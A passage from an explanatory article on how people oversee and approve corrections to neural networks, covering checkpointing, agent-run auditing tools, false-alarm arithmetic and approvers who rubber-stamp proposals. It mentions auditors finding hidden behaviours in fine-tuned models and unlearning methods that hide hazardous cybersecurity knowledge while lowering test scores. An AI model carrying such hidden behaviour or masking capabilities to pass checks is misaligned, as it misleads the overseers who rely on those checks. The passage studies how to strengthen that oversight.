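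As a compromise, the program can save a checkpoint, carry on, and return to the checkpoint only if the expert objects. If the expert objects at one checkpoint in ten, the run loses about two hours of computation instead of twenty. Early in training, this has no advantage, because experts are likely to object nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues' system can already save and reload checkpoints, and developers can add their own actions to it, so in principle it could also support corrections to features. Zhang and colleagues have not tried this.

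### When a person only approves

The largest saving in labour comes from having software do the inspection. Goodfire offers its intentional-design tools to other companies through a platform called In Silico, where an agent plans and runs experiments on a model and returns the results. Goodfire says the platform can find spurious correlations, diagnose problems in a model's internal representations and help to remove them, but the product page gives no success rates.

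Shone and Dunlap's work gives some independent indication of what such agents can do. They had a Claude agent or a simple search program choose neurons using each neuron's description and examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

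Approval still leaves a labour problem if faults are rare. Suppose that 340 of the 34 million features are faulty, and that software correctly judges 99% of the faulty features and 99% of the sound ones. It would flag 337 faulty features and about 340,000 sound ones. A person who gave each flag a minute would spend 2.8 working years on them, and only about one flag in a thousand would mark a faulty feature. Stricter software would produce fewer false alarms but would also miss more faults, which the person would never see.

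People may also approve proposed corrections too readily. In the email experiment, more than a third of those who could change the model's concepts never did, and a tool that requires only approval makes agreeing even easier. Each correction comes with a reason, and earlier experiments gave little evidence that people can tell a faithful explanation from a persuasive one.

A good test score is also not enough reason to approve a correction. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A person who saw only the lower cybersecurity test score would have approved these corrections.

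People can still judge which cues should count. The plant physiologist needed only one rule, that the background is never a valid reason, to correct a network on 2,410 images, and software could not have derived that rule by inspecting the data. An approver who writes such rules and can refuse proposals that break them is still correcting the network, but signing off on whatever the agent suggests does not count as correction.

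If an approver accepts 95% of proposals, the acceptance rate alone can't show whether the software is very good or the approver has stopped reading. Developers could find out by mixing 50 deliberately bad corrections in among 1,000 and counting how many the approver rejects. At a minute per correction, the test would take about 17 hours.
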